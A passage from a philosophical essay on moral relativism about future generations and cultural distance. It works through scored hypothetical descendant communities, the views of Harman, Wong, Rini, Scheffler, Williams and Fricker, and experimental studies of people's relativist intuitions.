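F have 3 more points of liberty than D and 6 fewer points of care. At the present weights, the extra liberty adds 2.1 to F's score relative to D's and the missing care subtracts 1.8, so F lead by 0.3. At the weights that D and F both hold, the extra liberty adds 0.9 and the missing care subtracts 4.2, so D lead by 3.3.

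The "own standard" column mixes scores from several standards, so it doesn't rank the four groups. Suppose Descendants E decide to measure output from 0 to 5 instead of from 0 to 10. Their score drops from 9 to 4.5 and they fall from first place to third, though their lives are unchanged. Nora could likewise double her weights to 1.4 and 0.6. She would then score her own community at 13.6 and D at 10.4, and all her comparisons would stay the same. Multiplying all the scores from one standard by the same positive number changes nothing that matters to the people who hold that standard, but it can reorder a list that mixes several standards.

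Harman points out that George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and that it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall apart from any comparison class. It makes no more sense to ask whether E's 9 beats the present community's 6.8, or whether the present community and D, with 6.8 each, are equally good. D and F, however, hold the same weights, so their scores of 6.8 and 3.5 come from one standard, and D live better than F by that standard.

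Converting each group's score to a share of its own best possible score doesn't fix the mixed column, because the shares depend on where the zero point is set. F achieve 3.5 out of 6.8, or about 51%, and the others achieve 100%. Adding 10 to every score would leave every ranking within a standard unchanged but raise F's share to 13.5 out of 16.8, or about 80%. The only result that doesn't depend on such choices is whether a group lives as well as it could by its own standard. Agent relativists need only that, but it is a yes-or-no result and doesn't show which future is better.

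Wong's theory doesn't supply a common ranking either. Let *w* again be the weight on liberty. D score 8 − 4*w* and F score 2 + 5*w*, so they tie when *w* is two thirds. Adequate standards rank D higher if *w* is below two thirds and F higher if it is above. Nora's weight is 0.7, but at 0.65 she would prefer D, by 5.4 to 5.25. Wong would presumably say that her preference for F is true when she states it, that someone with slightly different priorities could truly deny it, and that F are in any case failing by a morality they accept.

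### Acts, value systems and futures

Much of the remaining dispute comes from using one theory to judge different kinds of thing. Harman presents his normative moral relativism only as a thesis about agents, separate from any thesis about what moral judgements mean or whether conflicting ones can both be right. This leaves open whether it also covers value systems and whole futures. The argument that follows is a reconstruction, not something he published.

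An act is the easiest of the three to judge. Suppose that in 2300 a member of Descendants F leaves his sick father alone for a month. The act has an agent, who accepts a demand to look after his family and could have met it, so agent relativists can say that he did wrong. The only complication is describing what he did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher J. David Velleman argues from ethnography and history that communities differ in the kinds of action available to their members. F might have a recognized practice of leaving the sick in solitude, for which the present community has no word. Nora would have to understand that practice before she could judge the son by any standard, his or hers.

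A value system is harder to judge than an act. To decide whether the weights of Descendants D are better than the present ones, an agent relativist might judge each group's weights by that group's own standard. But if people live in the way that scores highest by the values they hold, every value system passes this test, because holding other values would lead to a life that scores no higher by the original ones. If the present community and D swapped values, each one's score would fall from 6.8 to 5.2 by its original weights. E would lose output, or at least gain none, by valuing anything else. All three systems pass, so passing is no evidence that a system is good.

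A group's values can fail by their own standard if the group would do better by that standard with different values. Descendants F score 3.5 by their own weights, but if they held Nora's values and lived up to them, they would live as the present community does and score 5.2 by their current weights. Harman's account of reasoning also leaves room for values to fail by being incoherent, but a thoroughly coherent group of Descendants E would pass that test.

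A group also cannot give its values authority by agreeing to them. In discussing theories like Harman's, the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether people must first have agreed to keep their agreements. Values usually change without anyone deciding that they should. Agent relativists can judge a parliament's act of rewriting the schoolbooks. But when millions of parents each pass on slightly less of the values they inherited, the result may be a new value system that nobody adopted, with no act of adoption to judge.

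A whole future includes everything that happens in it, including epidemics and births as well as what people do. It has no single agent whose standard could apply. Imagine that half the population of 2300 are Descendants D and half are Descendants E. An agent relativist who wanted a verdict on that future could try three methods:

- **Adding up.** Each half judges its own way of life, and we average the scores. The result then depends on whether E measure output out of 5, 10 or 100.
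- **Voting.** Every inhabitant judges the whole, and the majority decides. E could then make the future good by having more children than D.
- **Treating humanity as one agent.** If this agent includes everyone from now on, it includes Nora, so her weights are part of the standard that the proposal was meant to replace.

An empty future is the clearest case where agent relativism does not apply. If humanity dies out in 2200, nobody will be alive in 2300 to have a standard. Even so, most people would think human extinction a very great loss.

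The division into "us" and "them" is also artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns relativists against a "Mondrian image" of the world, in which societies are separate blocks with their own distinctive values. The warning is about societies that exist at the same time, but it applies at least as well to generations. Some people will have known Nora's grandchildren and taught Tomas's grandparents, and many of them will hold weights between 0.7 and 0.3. Anyone who sets a date when the descendants' standard replaces the present one therefore has to defend that choice.

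### Whether an agent relativist can call a future a loss

An agent relativist can judge a whole future, but not on the basis of agent relativism, which covers what agents ought to do and not what ought to be the case. She could refuse to judge futures, or she could judge them by her own standard, which would make her an appraiser relativist about futures. She can consistently be an agent relativist about acts and an appraiser relativist about futures, just as someone can say that nobody was at fault for an earthquake and that a great deal was lost in it.

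For the same reason, Nora can't use the inhabitants' approval of their future to show that it isn't a loss. Their approval may show that they act rightly by their own standard, but the question was whether their future is a loss. She also can't infer that a way of life is worse because the people living it act wrongly. Descendants F do wrong and D don't, but she still ranks F's way of life slightly higher.

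Some people come to agent relativism because they dislike judging strangers by local values. But to judge whether a future would be good or bad, they have to use somebody's values, probably their own.

Moral progress raises the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the abolition of slavery in the United States. If American standards permitted slavery before the Civil War and forbade it afterwards, relativists seem able to report a change but not an improvement, since calling it an improvement requires a standard that applied both before and after. Relativists can answer that abolitionists were already arguing against slavery before the war, and that the country came to accept what its existing values implied. According to the encyclopedia, this answer probably doesn't fit every supposed case of progress.

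The weights determine when such an answer is available. If a society gives up some liberty for more care, the change is an improvement by the present weights when the gain in care is more than 7/3 (about 2.33) times the loss of liberty, and by D's weights when it is more than 3/7 (about 0.43) times the loss. Both generations therefore call the change progress if the ratio of care gained to liberty lost is above 2.33, and decline if it is below 0.43. Between the two figures they disagree. The change from the present community to D swaps 4 points of liberty for 4 of care, a ratio of 1, so it falls in the disputed range. Had D lost only 2 points of liberty and gained 5 of care, Nora would have scored D at 6.9 and her own community at 6.8, and she and Tomas could have agreed that history had gone well.

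So relativists can call a change progress without qualification when every standard involved favors it. Wong finds overlap between adequate moralities, which makes such cases more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

### When the people deciding are the agents

The result is different when Nora is deciding what to do herself instead of judging Tomas. Suppose a parliament in 2026 must choose between three school programs. The first would keep values as they are, the second would lead to Descendants D, and the third would lead to Descendants E. Nora has a vote, and in deciding how to cast it she is both the agent and the appraiser. If only outcomes matter to her, then on both views she should prefer the first program (6.8) to the second (5.2) and the second to the third (1).

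This argument is also a reconstruction, though it needs only the definitions of the two views.

The two views agree whether or not Nora is self-centered. She might care about people living by their own values, whatever those are, and add a bonus to the score of any group that does. If the bonus is larger than 0.3, D overtake F in her ranking. The bonus doesn't help E catch up with the present community, which earns it too. Her standard might also include rules about means, such as a ban on deceiving children, which would exclude some programs however well they turned out. Both relativisms treat all of this the same way, since it is part of her standard.

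But the two views agree only about the decider's own act. Suppose Oskar, who sits in the same parliament, already cares only about output and votes for the third program. He isn't ignorant or confused. Nora can truly say that he does wrong if appraiser relativism is correct, but not if agent relativism is. Members of parliament often judge each other's votes, so this difference comes up often. When Nora decides whether to try to outvote him, however, she is judging her own act, and under both views she should use her own standard.

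The two views also differ in how they judge later acts. If the program for preserving present values succeeds for a century and the parliament of 2150 then abolishes it, agent relativists will find no fault with members who follow their own standard. An appraiser relativist alive today can truly say that the abolition would be wrong. Neither verdict lets Nora bind the parliament of 2150, so on either view she would need to plan for any disagreement she expects.

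### Justifying influence to people who do not yet exist

Perhaps Nora's own standard should make her slower to impose her values. Wong once defended a principle of this kind in his 1984 book *Moral Relativity*, and *Moral Relativity and Tolerance* (Wong 2013) reprints parts of that discussion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes it, the principle is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and suitably informed. The principle doesn't depend on relativism, but relativism makes it more demanding. Suppose a right to free speech holds in our society but not in one that restricts the press for the good of the community. Any argument we gave for interfering would appeal to values that have authority for us and not for them, so under the principle we should leave their press laws alone.

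When we apply the principle to descendants, its answer seems to depend on which descendants we ask. If Nora's parliament keeps liberty at 0.7, people who grow up under its program will agree with the choice, because by their weights the alternative would have been worse (5.2 against 6.8). If the parliament lets values drift, people who grow up with D's weights will be just as glad that it did. Every successful program can be justified to the people it produces. Even a founder who raises contented tenants can easily meet that test, and this is enough reason to distrust it.

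One could instead ask how the program would look to the people it prevents, who would otherwise have grown up. By that test, Nora can't justify holding the weights steady, because people with D's weights would object. She also can't justify preventing Descendants E, because people who cared only about output would object to losing any of it. A principle of tolerance seems too strong if it protects E's way of life before anyone lives that way. The parliament might require a justification that works for both sets of people. This would permit changes outside the disputed range, where every standard involved agrees, and very little else.

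Wong can reply that preventing people from becoming like Descendants E doesn't interfere with anybody. Tolerance protects what people do on the basis of their moral judgements, and if nobody ever comes to value only output, nobody acts on that judgement. This is a fair reading of the principle, but it would also excuse the founder of the tenants' schools, who made sure the tenants never formed objections. The children in those schools did exist, and the teaching affected them. But it is hard to say what a suitably informed child would accept, because on Harman's view what it is rational to accept depends partly on what one already accepts, and a five-year-old accepts very little.

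Wong took the principle from Kant, who rejected relativism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether someone who becomes a relativist still has a reason to hold it. Wong thought it might have grounds that don't depend on Kant. If Nora accepts the principle, it constrains her on both kinds of relativism, but if Oskar doesn't accept it, it will be hard to persuade him that it constrains him. So the principle, which a present standard may or may not include, doesn't make the two views disagree about what to do now.

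### Engineering the morality of later generations

Schools are an old way to shape descendants' values. In a 2015 guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, the philosopher Regina Rini considers newer ones. Psychologists and economists are learning to design institutions so that the easiest choice is also the socially valuable one, and gene editing might change how readily people trust others or favor their own ethnic group. She says nobody could program a particular moral belief this way, but we could make some moral beliefs more likely.

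Rini begins with the case for shaping the values of later generations. Morality is about what people should do, so if we can make later generations more caring or more respectful, we should help them act as they should. Some of our moral aims, such as ending racism and dealing with the injustices of climate change, will also take several generations to achieve.

The first argument gives an agent relativist little guidance. If what our descendants should do depends on the standard they accept, we could help them do what they should by giving them a standard that is easy to meet. For example, people whose only moral rule was to return borrowed tools would rarely do wrong. Nora wouldn't consider this an achievement, but only because she would be judging the outcome by her own standard. The second argument doesn't have this problem, because ending racism is a project of people alive today, and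 their own standard gives them a reason to recruit successors to it.

Rini then gives several reasons for leaving the future alone. One is that we ought to be extremely confident in our moral attitudes before we narrow the possibilities for change. She asks whether anyone would want to settle attitudes now about who owns forms of media that won't be invented for another century. This reason applies to relativists as well as to objectivists, who believe there is a moral truth to be wrong about. Relativists can be wrong about the facts and about what they would value after further thought. Nora prefers F's way of life to D's by 0.3 points, and a shift of 0.05 in her weight on liberty would reverse that preference, so it would be reckless of her to edit anyone's genes because of it. She can be much more confident in her verdict on Descendants E.

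Rini also worries that those who benefit from existing arrangements would probably control the technology and might use it to produce people less willing to question oppressive norms. Anyone who gives reasonable weight to liberty, including most people who would vote for Descendants D, will share this worry without needing to settle a dispute in metaethics.

The last two objections are that shaping people's morality may disrespect their free agency, and that they may rightly resent an influence they can't escape. Engineers can prevent the resentment by also teaching people gratitude, but that doesn't remove the disrespect. If Nora's standard forbids treating people as material, she can condemn the engineering even when the people it shapes are delighted with the result. If the engineers accept the same standard, she can truly say that they do wrong on either kind of relativism. If they don't,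 she can truly say so only on appraiser relativism.

One of Rini's readers asked whether teaching moral philosophy already counts as interfering with the future of morality. She replied that the effects of teaching are comparatively small, or that we have at least already taken account of them, which isn't true of the new technologies. The reader was not convinced, arguing that universal education, universal suffrage and telecommunications had enormously changed how people pass on their ethics. Another reader compared moral engineering with new drugs, which go through years of testing, and asked what standard anyone could use to test a moral modification. Relativists can answer that the testers would use their own standard, though that is not reassuring.

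Rini concludes that philosophers can no longer separate questions about what morality is from questions about what to do. This seems right about the choice between relativism and objectivism. Someone who thinks there is a moral truth that people may discover later has a reason to keep the future open, and a relativist may lack that reason. It seems less true of the choice between appraiser and agent relativism, at least for a person deciding how to act, because under either view she judges by the standard she already has.

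In *Future value change* (2022), Hopster offers a method that relies on that standard, but he says little about its status. He borrows from climate research, where some scientists argue that planners should concentrate on realistic harmful outcomes and worry less about assigning each a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called it highly unlikely that the Atlantic gulf stream would be overturned this century, but Hopster thinks this is probably a realistic possibility, and it would do great harm. He suggests that engineers should similarly ask first which changes in values would be most harmful, then whether they could realistically happen, and keep their designs adaptable.

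In practice, planners will have to decide what counts as harmful, and Hopster's own history suggests that they are likely to overlook values that emerge later. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, while chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s. A planner in 1900 who scored the future by her own weights would have counted the loss of chastity against us and given us no credit for sustainability. Nora's table gives output no weight, which seems right in the case of E, but it would also give no weight to a value she might have come to admire. This is a reason to prefer adaptable designs to permanent ones, and Nora can accept it by her own standards if she thinks her list of values may be incomplete.

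### Attachment as a reason to care about successors

Samuel Scheffler, in lectures at Oxford in 2015 that drew on a draft of his book *Why Worry about Future Generations?*, defended a way of caring about the future that hardly needs a verdict on whole futures. Philosophers who write about future generations often look for a theory that ranks every possible population and then tell us to bring about the best. Scheffler thinks our reasons don't depend on finding such a theory. He describes reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity, all of which depend on what we already value and on a conservative disposition to preserve it. (He doesn't mean political conservatism.)

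Both kinds of relativist can accept this, since the reasons belong to the people who are acting now. It especially suits agent relativists, who have no standard for ranking futures, because Scheffler doesn't require one. In a review of the book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler only points out that future generations already matter to us, not that they should. A universalist will find this objection serious, but it will trouble a relativist of Harman's kind less, because he thinks people's reasons must start from their existing concerns.

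On Scheffler's view, a future can also involve a loss without being worse, a distinction that Nora's scores don't capture. He draws on G. A. Cohen, who argued that we have some reason to preserve particular valuable things even when we could replace them with something of greater value. On Cohen's account, someone who cares only about the total sees no difference between adding something worth 5 without destroying anything and destroying something worth 5 to add something worth 10. If Nora came to give liberty and care equal weight, so that her own community and Descendants D both scored 6, she would no longer think D's way of life worse. But she could still be sorry that nobody in 2300 kept a diary their family didn't read, or moved to a strange city simply because they wanted to.

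The disposition to preserve doesn't settle how much drift to resist. Scheffler says that we want our successors to live in conditions that allow them to flourish, and he thinks conservatism is compatible with change. Descendants D flourish by their own standard but have lost many of the practices Nora loves. She has a reason to hold on to those practices for her successors' sake if "flourish" means flourish as she understands it, and a reason to let them go if it means flourish as her successors understand it. Both wishes are hers, so she can't use appraiser or agent relativism to choose between them.

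Descendants E are a harder test. Scheffler thinks that valuing something, unlike merely believing it valuable, requires attachment, and that nobody can be attached in this way to people who don't yet exist. So Nora's concern for future people has to come through things she knows, such as humanity and the activities she hopes will continue. E would continue almost none of those activities. This view seems to imply that the further values drift, the less reason people alive now have to care whether the resulting population exists, though they have as much reason as ever to try to prevent the drift.

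## Whether distance between judge and judged matters

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that when two ways of life are far enough apart, people in one should make hardly any moral judgements about the other, no matter whose standard they use. He called this view the "relativism of distance".

### Real and notional confrontation

Williams set out the view in a 1975 paper and developed it in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He distinguished it from two more familiar positions, which *The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance* (Fricker 2010) describes. "Vulgar relativism" claims that "right" means "right for a given society" and concludes that it is wrong to judge other societies. Williams replied that this refutes itself, because the "wrong" in the conclusion isn't relative to any society. Standard relativism holds that when two cultures favor different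 practices, each practice is right for the culture that favors it. Williams objected that this still tells people what to judge, whereas his own view tells them which judgements they need not make. Fricker notes that he usually made the stronger claim that such judgements are inappropriate.

Williams's test is whether the other outlook is a real option for a group of people. It is one if they could adopt it in their actual historical circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale, and could afterwards make sense of having converted. The group's confrontation with the outlook is real if the outlook passes this test and notional otherwise. Williams allowed that this is a matter of degree.

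His examples of notional confrontation include the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai. He said "there is no way of living them" now. People today could buy armor and swear loyalty to a lord, but they would only be acting. He compared this to someone trying to live as a Teutonic Knight in 1930s Nuremberg.

Williams thought that appraisal gets its point from a relation to our own concerns. That relation is missing in notional confrontations, so there is no point in using words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" there. He made an exception for "just" and "unjust" because these words apply to whole societies, present ideas of social justice have recognizable roots in the past, and one can call a society unjust without asking whether anybody was to blame. So on his view a modern reader may call feudal Japan unjust, but there is no point in calling the samurai's outlook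 wrong.

Williams didn't extend this leniency to living foreigners. He thought all confrontations between cultures in the modern world are real. Standard relativism always comes too early or too late, because two societies have no occasion to judge each other before they meet, and once they have met they must work out how to deal with each other.

Williams also differed from Harman, who thought some judgements do not apply to the beings from outer space because they lack our reasons. Williams agreed that a man has a reason to treat his wife better only if something in his existing motivations could lead him to do so. But he thought other people may call the man heartless and blame him even if he has no such reason.

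### Fricker's objections and Gray's defense

Fricker argues that Williams's test rules out moral judgements he wanted to allow. She doubts that a group of Western liberals could adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village and live by it at home. If they couldn't, their confrontation with the village is notional by Williams's definition, and moral judgement is ruled out. But Williams wanted to keep moral judgement between living cultures.

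The same problem arises with the recent past. Few people now could believe that women lack the standing to vote, or feel shame at an uncovered ankle, so Victorian morality isn't a real option either. But Williams didn't want to exempt the Victorians from judgment. If real confrontation requires that people could actually convert, it excludes almost every past society, including those he thought we could judge.

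Fricker also asks why conversion should matter. Whether a group could live by an old morality depends on accidents, such as how many others would join in and how much freedom the surrounding society gives them. It is hard to see why these should decide whether someone may call an old practice cruel. She thinks the exception for justice undermines the rule as well. If we can call societies in the distant past unjust because our concept of justice has ancestors there, the same reasoning applies to many other moral concepts.

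Williams himself explained how people can apply moral words to other cultures. People who reject human sacrifice may not share the concepts of a society that practices it, but they can see that somebody is deliberately killing a captive, and that is enough to make their horror intelligible. Fricker sees no reason why we could not judge the dead in the same way.

Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, thinks that Williams can meet these objections. He reinterprets Williams's term "outlook" so that the test no longer misclassifies contemporary and recent societies. The result does seem to depend on how the term is defined. If an outlook includes everyday feelings, such as those about showing one's ankles, we cannot convert to Victorian morality. If it consists only of someone's most general convictions, many people today could probably convert to a Victorian's,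 and may already have done so. But a looser definition helps only with where to draw the line, and does not answer Fricker's other question of why the possibility of conversion should bear on judgement.

### Which kind of confrontation we have with descendants

Williams wrote that his relativism can apply to the future as well as to the past. By his test, Descendants D are probably a real option for Nora. Many people already put care before liberty, and she could join them and later explain why. She couldn't use machines or institutions that don't exist yet, but she might not need them to live by D's priorities.

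Nora and her friends' confrontation with descendants E, however, is notional, because they could not come to regard freedom and friendship as worthless without deceiving themselves. Under the test, she may therefore judge D, about whom she might easily change her mind, but not E, about whom she is surest. She could still call E's society unjust if it kills people who are too old to work, but she couldn't say that its outlook is bad.

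Gradual change makes this stranger. Suppose that people can convert only to a standard whose weight on liberty is within 0.2 of their own. Nora's weight is 0.7. A middle generation gives liberty 0.5 and lives with 6 points of liberty and 6 of care, and its grandchildren are Descendants D, with a weight of 0.3. Each step is a real option for the people who take it, but D's standard is not a real option for Nora. She may say that the middle generation lives worse than she does, by 6.0 against 6.8, but not that D do, even though D score 5.2 and have gone twice as far in the direction she objects to. On Williams's point about degrees, her judgements would lose force gradually instead of stopping suddenly, but they would still lose force as the loss, by her standard, grew.

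His reason for the rule applies to descendants less well than the test does. Judging the samurai has little to do with our concerns because nobody can do anything about samurai, but judging E has a great deal to do with Nora's concerns as long as her vote on the school programs might help to prevent E. Tomas, living in 2300, can't affect Nora and knows her only as history. If appraisal needs a practical point, Nora may judge Tomas, but he has little reason to judge her.

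A theory built on this asymmetry would not be Williams's. Fricker considers the idea that he thought of moral appraisal as a way of dealing with other people, and she notes that this idea can't distinguish the samurai from the Victorians, since we can influence neither. Nor can it distinguish D from E if the same parliament could bring about either. Distance would then depend on how far Nora's influence reached, not on how alien people's values were.

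Ignorance is another reason to hold back from judging future people. Fricker agrees that we need an informed understanding of a past society before we judge it, but denies that this supports relativism. Nobody has such an understanding of the real people of 2300. Nora can judge Descendants D only because somebody has described them to her. If she holds back from judging her actual successors, it may simply be because she doesn't know what they will be like.

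Williams does have useful advice for someone whose successors will reject her values. His "queasy liberal" reasons that if liberalism is correct, everyone in the past ought to have been liberal, so they were all bad or stupid. The liberal finds this absurd and begins to doubt liberalism. Williams thought the liberal should keep his liberalism and give up the assumption that a correct morality applies to everyone who has ever lived. Nora could likewise remain committed to liberty without concluding that D is wicked or confused. Heysse (2010) observes that we know appalling practices once had sincere support, yet we don't regard our own outlook as one option among many. Tomas will probably look back on Nora in the same way.

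### Blame and admiration across time

Fricker suspects Williams was really worried about blame, and her own proposal, the relativism of blame, relativizes only blame. She imagines a schoolmaster who regularly caned boys a few decades ago. He wasn't sadistic or self-deceived, and nearly everyone around him thought caning was a proper part of discipline. Fricker says the caning was bad, because it was violence against children, but that we shouldn't blame him for it. She thinks blame is out of place when someone's position in history or culture kept them from forming the moral thought they needed.

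The excuse covers only ignorance with that kind of cause. A brutish schoolmaster today who can't see that caning is brutal, when everybody around him can, is still to blame. So is a schoolmaster from the earlier period who saw that it was brutal and carried on, though the risk of losing his job might reduce the blame to almost nothing. Fricker admits that the boundary is vague, and leaves open whether the excuse covers a teenager raised in a gang culture. For people it does cover, she recommends a milder response than blame, which she calls moral-epistemic disappointment, where we criticize someone for not seeing what their time made hard to see.

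This excuse would cover Nora. If the people of 2300 have understood something about care that hardly anyone grasps now, Tomas can think she lived badly without blaming her. The excuse less clearly covers Tomas. The schoolmaster lived before anyone had the insight he lacked, but Tomas can read Nora's defense of liberty in the archive. Fricker's standard for blame is the routine moral thinking of a person's own day, and by that standard Tomas would probably still be excused. But if his society lost Nora's idea because an earlier government censored it, the censors knew the idea and are the people to blame.

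Newspapers and politicians also make a version of this argument. In *It was a Different Time*, Archer and Matheson examine the claim that Britain should keep celebrating Winston Churchill because nobody should judge him by today's standards. They hold that Churchill played a pivotal role in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 1.5 and 3 million people, and that he blamed the Bengalis for it. They consider three versions of the defense to find the most plausible one.

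According to temporal moral relativism, the standards dominant when someone acted determine whether the act was wrong. This is a form of agent relativism that selects standards by date. Anyone applying it to Churchill in 1943 has to choose whose standards count, because the starving Bengalis did not share those of the English ruling class, and many critics think Churchill's racism was extreme even by ruling-class standards. Archer and Matheson also find a dilemma in the theory. Churchill's defenders say that it is *unfair* to judge him by today's standards. But whether something is unfair is a moral question, so on this theory today's standards determine whether the defenders are right. The defenders are usually complaining that most people today disagree with them, which suggests that today's standards don't support their complaint.

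The second version, Fricker's relativism of blame, explains the talk of unfairness better and lets defenders admit that Churchill did wrong. But a nation can decline to blame someone without putting up a statue of him. The excuse also fits Churchill poorly, because as prime minister he helped to shape the views that supposedly excuse him.

Archer and Matheson think the third version, ideals relativism, is the best interpretation of the defense. On this account, admiring someone means seeing them as living up to an ideal, such as that of a heroic leader, and societies differ in what they take an ideal to require. Admiration is fitting if the person lived up to an ideal of their own time and that ideal overlaps enough with the admirer's version of it, so it depends on the ideals of both agent and appraiser. Causing a famine among colonial subjects was as wrong in the 1940s as it is now, but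 it may have been compatible with the ideal of a heroic leader then and not now. Churchill could have been a fitting object of admiration in the 1980s and no longer be one in the 2020s.

Ideals relativism requires overlap between particular ideals, even if the moralities as a whole differ more. It therefore makes finer distinctions than Williams's test, which applies to entire outlooks. Suppose an engineer among Descendants E stays on a failing dam all night to protect the factories, and drowns saving the valley below. Nora's ideal of a brave engineer may overlap enough with his society's for her to admire him, even though she could never live by its values. But she probably has no ideal close enough to that of a neighbor who is proud of having worked through his daughter's funeral.

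### Whether distant communities share a question

Velleman gives another account of why distance matters. He thinks that communities differ in the kinds of action available to their members, so distant communities may have no common list of acts to disagree about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he traces both these kinds of action and people's reasons for acting to community members' need to interpret one another. On his account, the communities' moralities deal with the same basic themes in incompatible ways, and each is valid only locally. In LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he declines to argue for relativism and says that the case for it is "a pair of observations".

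Suppose that by 2300 Descendants D treat letters as belonging to the household. Nora asks Tomas, one of these descendants, whether it is wrong to read other people's mail. Tomas has no idea of a letter as one person's property, so he sees reading a relative's letter as catching up on family news, which he believes nobody could think wrong. If he answers "no", he therefore hasn't rejected Nora's view.

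Williams's remark about the captive suggests how Nora could respond. She can ask Tomas about reading something its writer hoped no one else would see. He can understand this description even if he has never used it, and they can then disagree about whether the writer's hope matters. Thin descriptions like this will often supply a shared question. Velleman could still say that Tomas has no reason to care about the answer, since reasons come from a community's own practices, but this objection no longer depends on the lack of a shared question.

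The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that disagreement can't go very deep. If we translate a foreign word as "tree" and then find that its users seem wrong about nearly everything to do with trees, we should suspect the translation. He applied this to moral words too. If Descendants E used "wrong" only for whatever reduces output, a historian might conclude that the word had changed meaning, and that E and Nora did not disagree morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes the reply that moral words may be more like "amusing" than "tree". People can find very different things funny without anyone suspecting a mistranslation.

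Both arguments work best for communities that have never met. Parents and children have to understand each other, so the pressure toward mutual interpretation that Velleman describes applies between each generation and the next. Nora and Tomas may lack a common vocabulary, but the people alive at any given time always shared one, and a historian could trace the changes between Nora's vocabulary and Tomas's.

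### How ordinary people judge across distance

Quintelier and colleagues dispute the psychological evidence that ordinary people are universalists about morality. Elliot Turiel and others reported that people think harming someone is wrong everywhere, but that breaking a convention, such as calling a teacher by her first name, is wrong only where the convention exists. Quintelier and colleagues object that these researchers defined moral rules as universal from the start and chose their examples to match. The researchers' questions also left much of the convention in place. A participant asked whether hitting a child for fun would be all right if no rule forbade it could assume that everybody would still disapprove. When Quintelier and colleagues varied several aspects of convention together, participants judged harmful acts less severely where convention clearly allowed them.

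Early evidence of relativism was slight. Goodwin and Darley (2008) asked participants whether certain statements were true or false, and what it meant if someone disagreed. In one experiment, 11 of 100 people said that a moral statement was true or false but that neither person in a disagreement about it had to be mistaken. In another, 12 of 152 said so.

Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) tested whether distance made a difference. Participants read about a man who killed his son because he found him very unattractive. One judge, always a classmate of the participant, thought this was wrong. A second thought it was right and was either another classmate, a person from a different culture or an extraterrestrial. Participants said how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. They agreed less when the second judge came from another culture than when both were classmates, and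 least when the second was an extraterrestrial.

These answers resemble a relativism of distance, and *Relativism of Distance* (Gaitán and Viciana 2018) connects Williams's theory with evidence that ordinary people are relativists about distance in both space and time. The resemblance is only partial, because Williams thought that living cultures were never too far apart for judgement, but Sarkissian's participants moved toward relativism when the second judge was merely a foreigner. Also, someone who denies that at least one judge must be wrong need not think that both are right. They might think that moral claims are neither true nor false, or that the extraterrestrial means something else by "right", as contextualists would say.

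Sarkissian and colleagues varied the judges and kept the killer the same, so their results bear on appraiser relativism. Quintelier and colleagues varied the agents as well. In their first experiment, with 991 people recruited online, mostly from the United States and India, an officer punishes a drunken sailor with five lashes. On one ship, everyone accepts whipping but not withholding food. On the other, everyone accepts withholding food but not whipping. The law allows both punishments. The whipping was judged permissible by 61% of participants when it happened on the ship that accepted it, and by 46% when it happened on the ship that didn't.

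The experimenters then had a sailor from the other ship say that the whipping was permissible, and asked participants whether this was true. Since the speaker's standard always differed from the officer's, participants who judged by the officer's standard would give the opposite answers to those who judged by the speaker's. A second experiment, with 653 people living in the United States, gave each participant one of three stories. The first repeated the whipping. In the second, an extraterrestrial kills his child for being ugly, either on a planet that prizes life or on one that prizes only beauty. In the third, a man puts his aging parents in an excellent home, either in a country where people think sons should do this or in one where they think sons should house their parents themselves.

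| Story | Judged the act by the agent's standard | Judged the remark by the agent's standard | Judged the remark by the speaker's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipping, first experiment | 17% | 14% | 8.4% |
| Whipping, second experiment | 21% | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Killing an ugly child | 21.1% | 22.3% | 27% |
| Care of parents | 62.1% | 64.2% | 3.7% |

Agent relativism was more common than appraiser relativism except in the extraterrestrial story. In the whipping and killing stories, most participants were neither kind of relativist. In the first experiment, 44% thought the whipping permissible on both ships and 37% thought it wrong on both.

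The high figures for the care of parents may not show relativism. A universalist could hold that people everywhere ought to look after their parents in the way their parents have been led to expect. Under this principle, the son is wrong in one country but not in the other, just as Jack and Mary are judged differently under the same driving rule. A universalist could explain the whipping answers similarly, by holding that it matters whether sailors accept the punishments they risk. Harman's definition depends on whether a shared principle explains the participants' answers, but participants weren't asked whether one did.

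Quintelier and colleagues conclude that relativism is a fairly stable intuition in some people, because those who judged the act by the agent's standard were more likely than average to judge the remark that way too. In the first experiment, 38% of them did so, compared with 14% of all participants. The association is clear, but most of them still gave answers that didn't match. The order of the questions also affected answers to the killing story. With one order, 28% of participants excused the father whose planet prized beauty and 3% excused the other father. With the reverse order, the figures were 23% and 14%. Every participant saw both versions, which may have led some to think the difference should matter.

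The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2026 revision) reports that people are more likely to be objectivists about robbery than about abortion, and about issues on which they hold strong beliefs or think that others agree. Wright and colleagues (2013) found that objectivism varied by issue even when participants decided for themselves which issues were moral. Perhaps many people are objectivists about some moral questions and relativists about others. Fisher and colleagues (2017) linked objectivist answers to competition rather than cooperation, and Rose and Nichols (2019) found that wanting to punish someone leads people to give such answers. Collier-Spruel and colleagues (2019) found that relativists tend to be somewhat more tolerant. Some studies of belief in moral objectivity have been replicated, including work by Wright (2018), and some have sampled several countries.

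The experiments weaken arguments that rely on what everyone supposedly thinks. Lyons, for example, appealed to a conviction, which he took philosophers and laymen to share, that only one of two conflicting moral judgements can be right. If a sizable minority don't share it, he needs another argument. But the results don't show which theory is right, because people who use moral words fluently may be mistaken about what, if anything, makes moral judgements true. The philosopher Michael Ruse thinks that there are no objective values, but that evolution made us all objectivists because we are more likely to act on values we take to be objective. On his view, even unanimous objectivism would be no evidence that objectivism is true.

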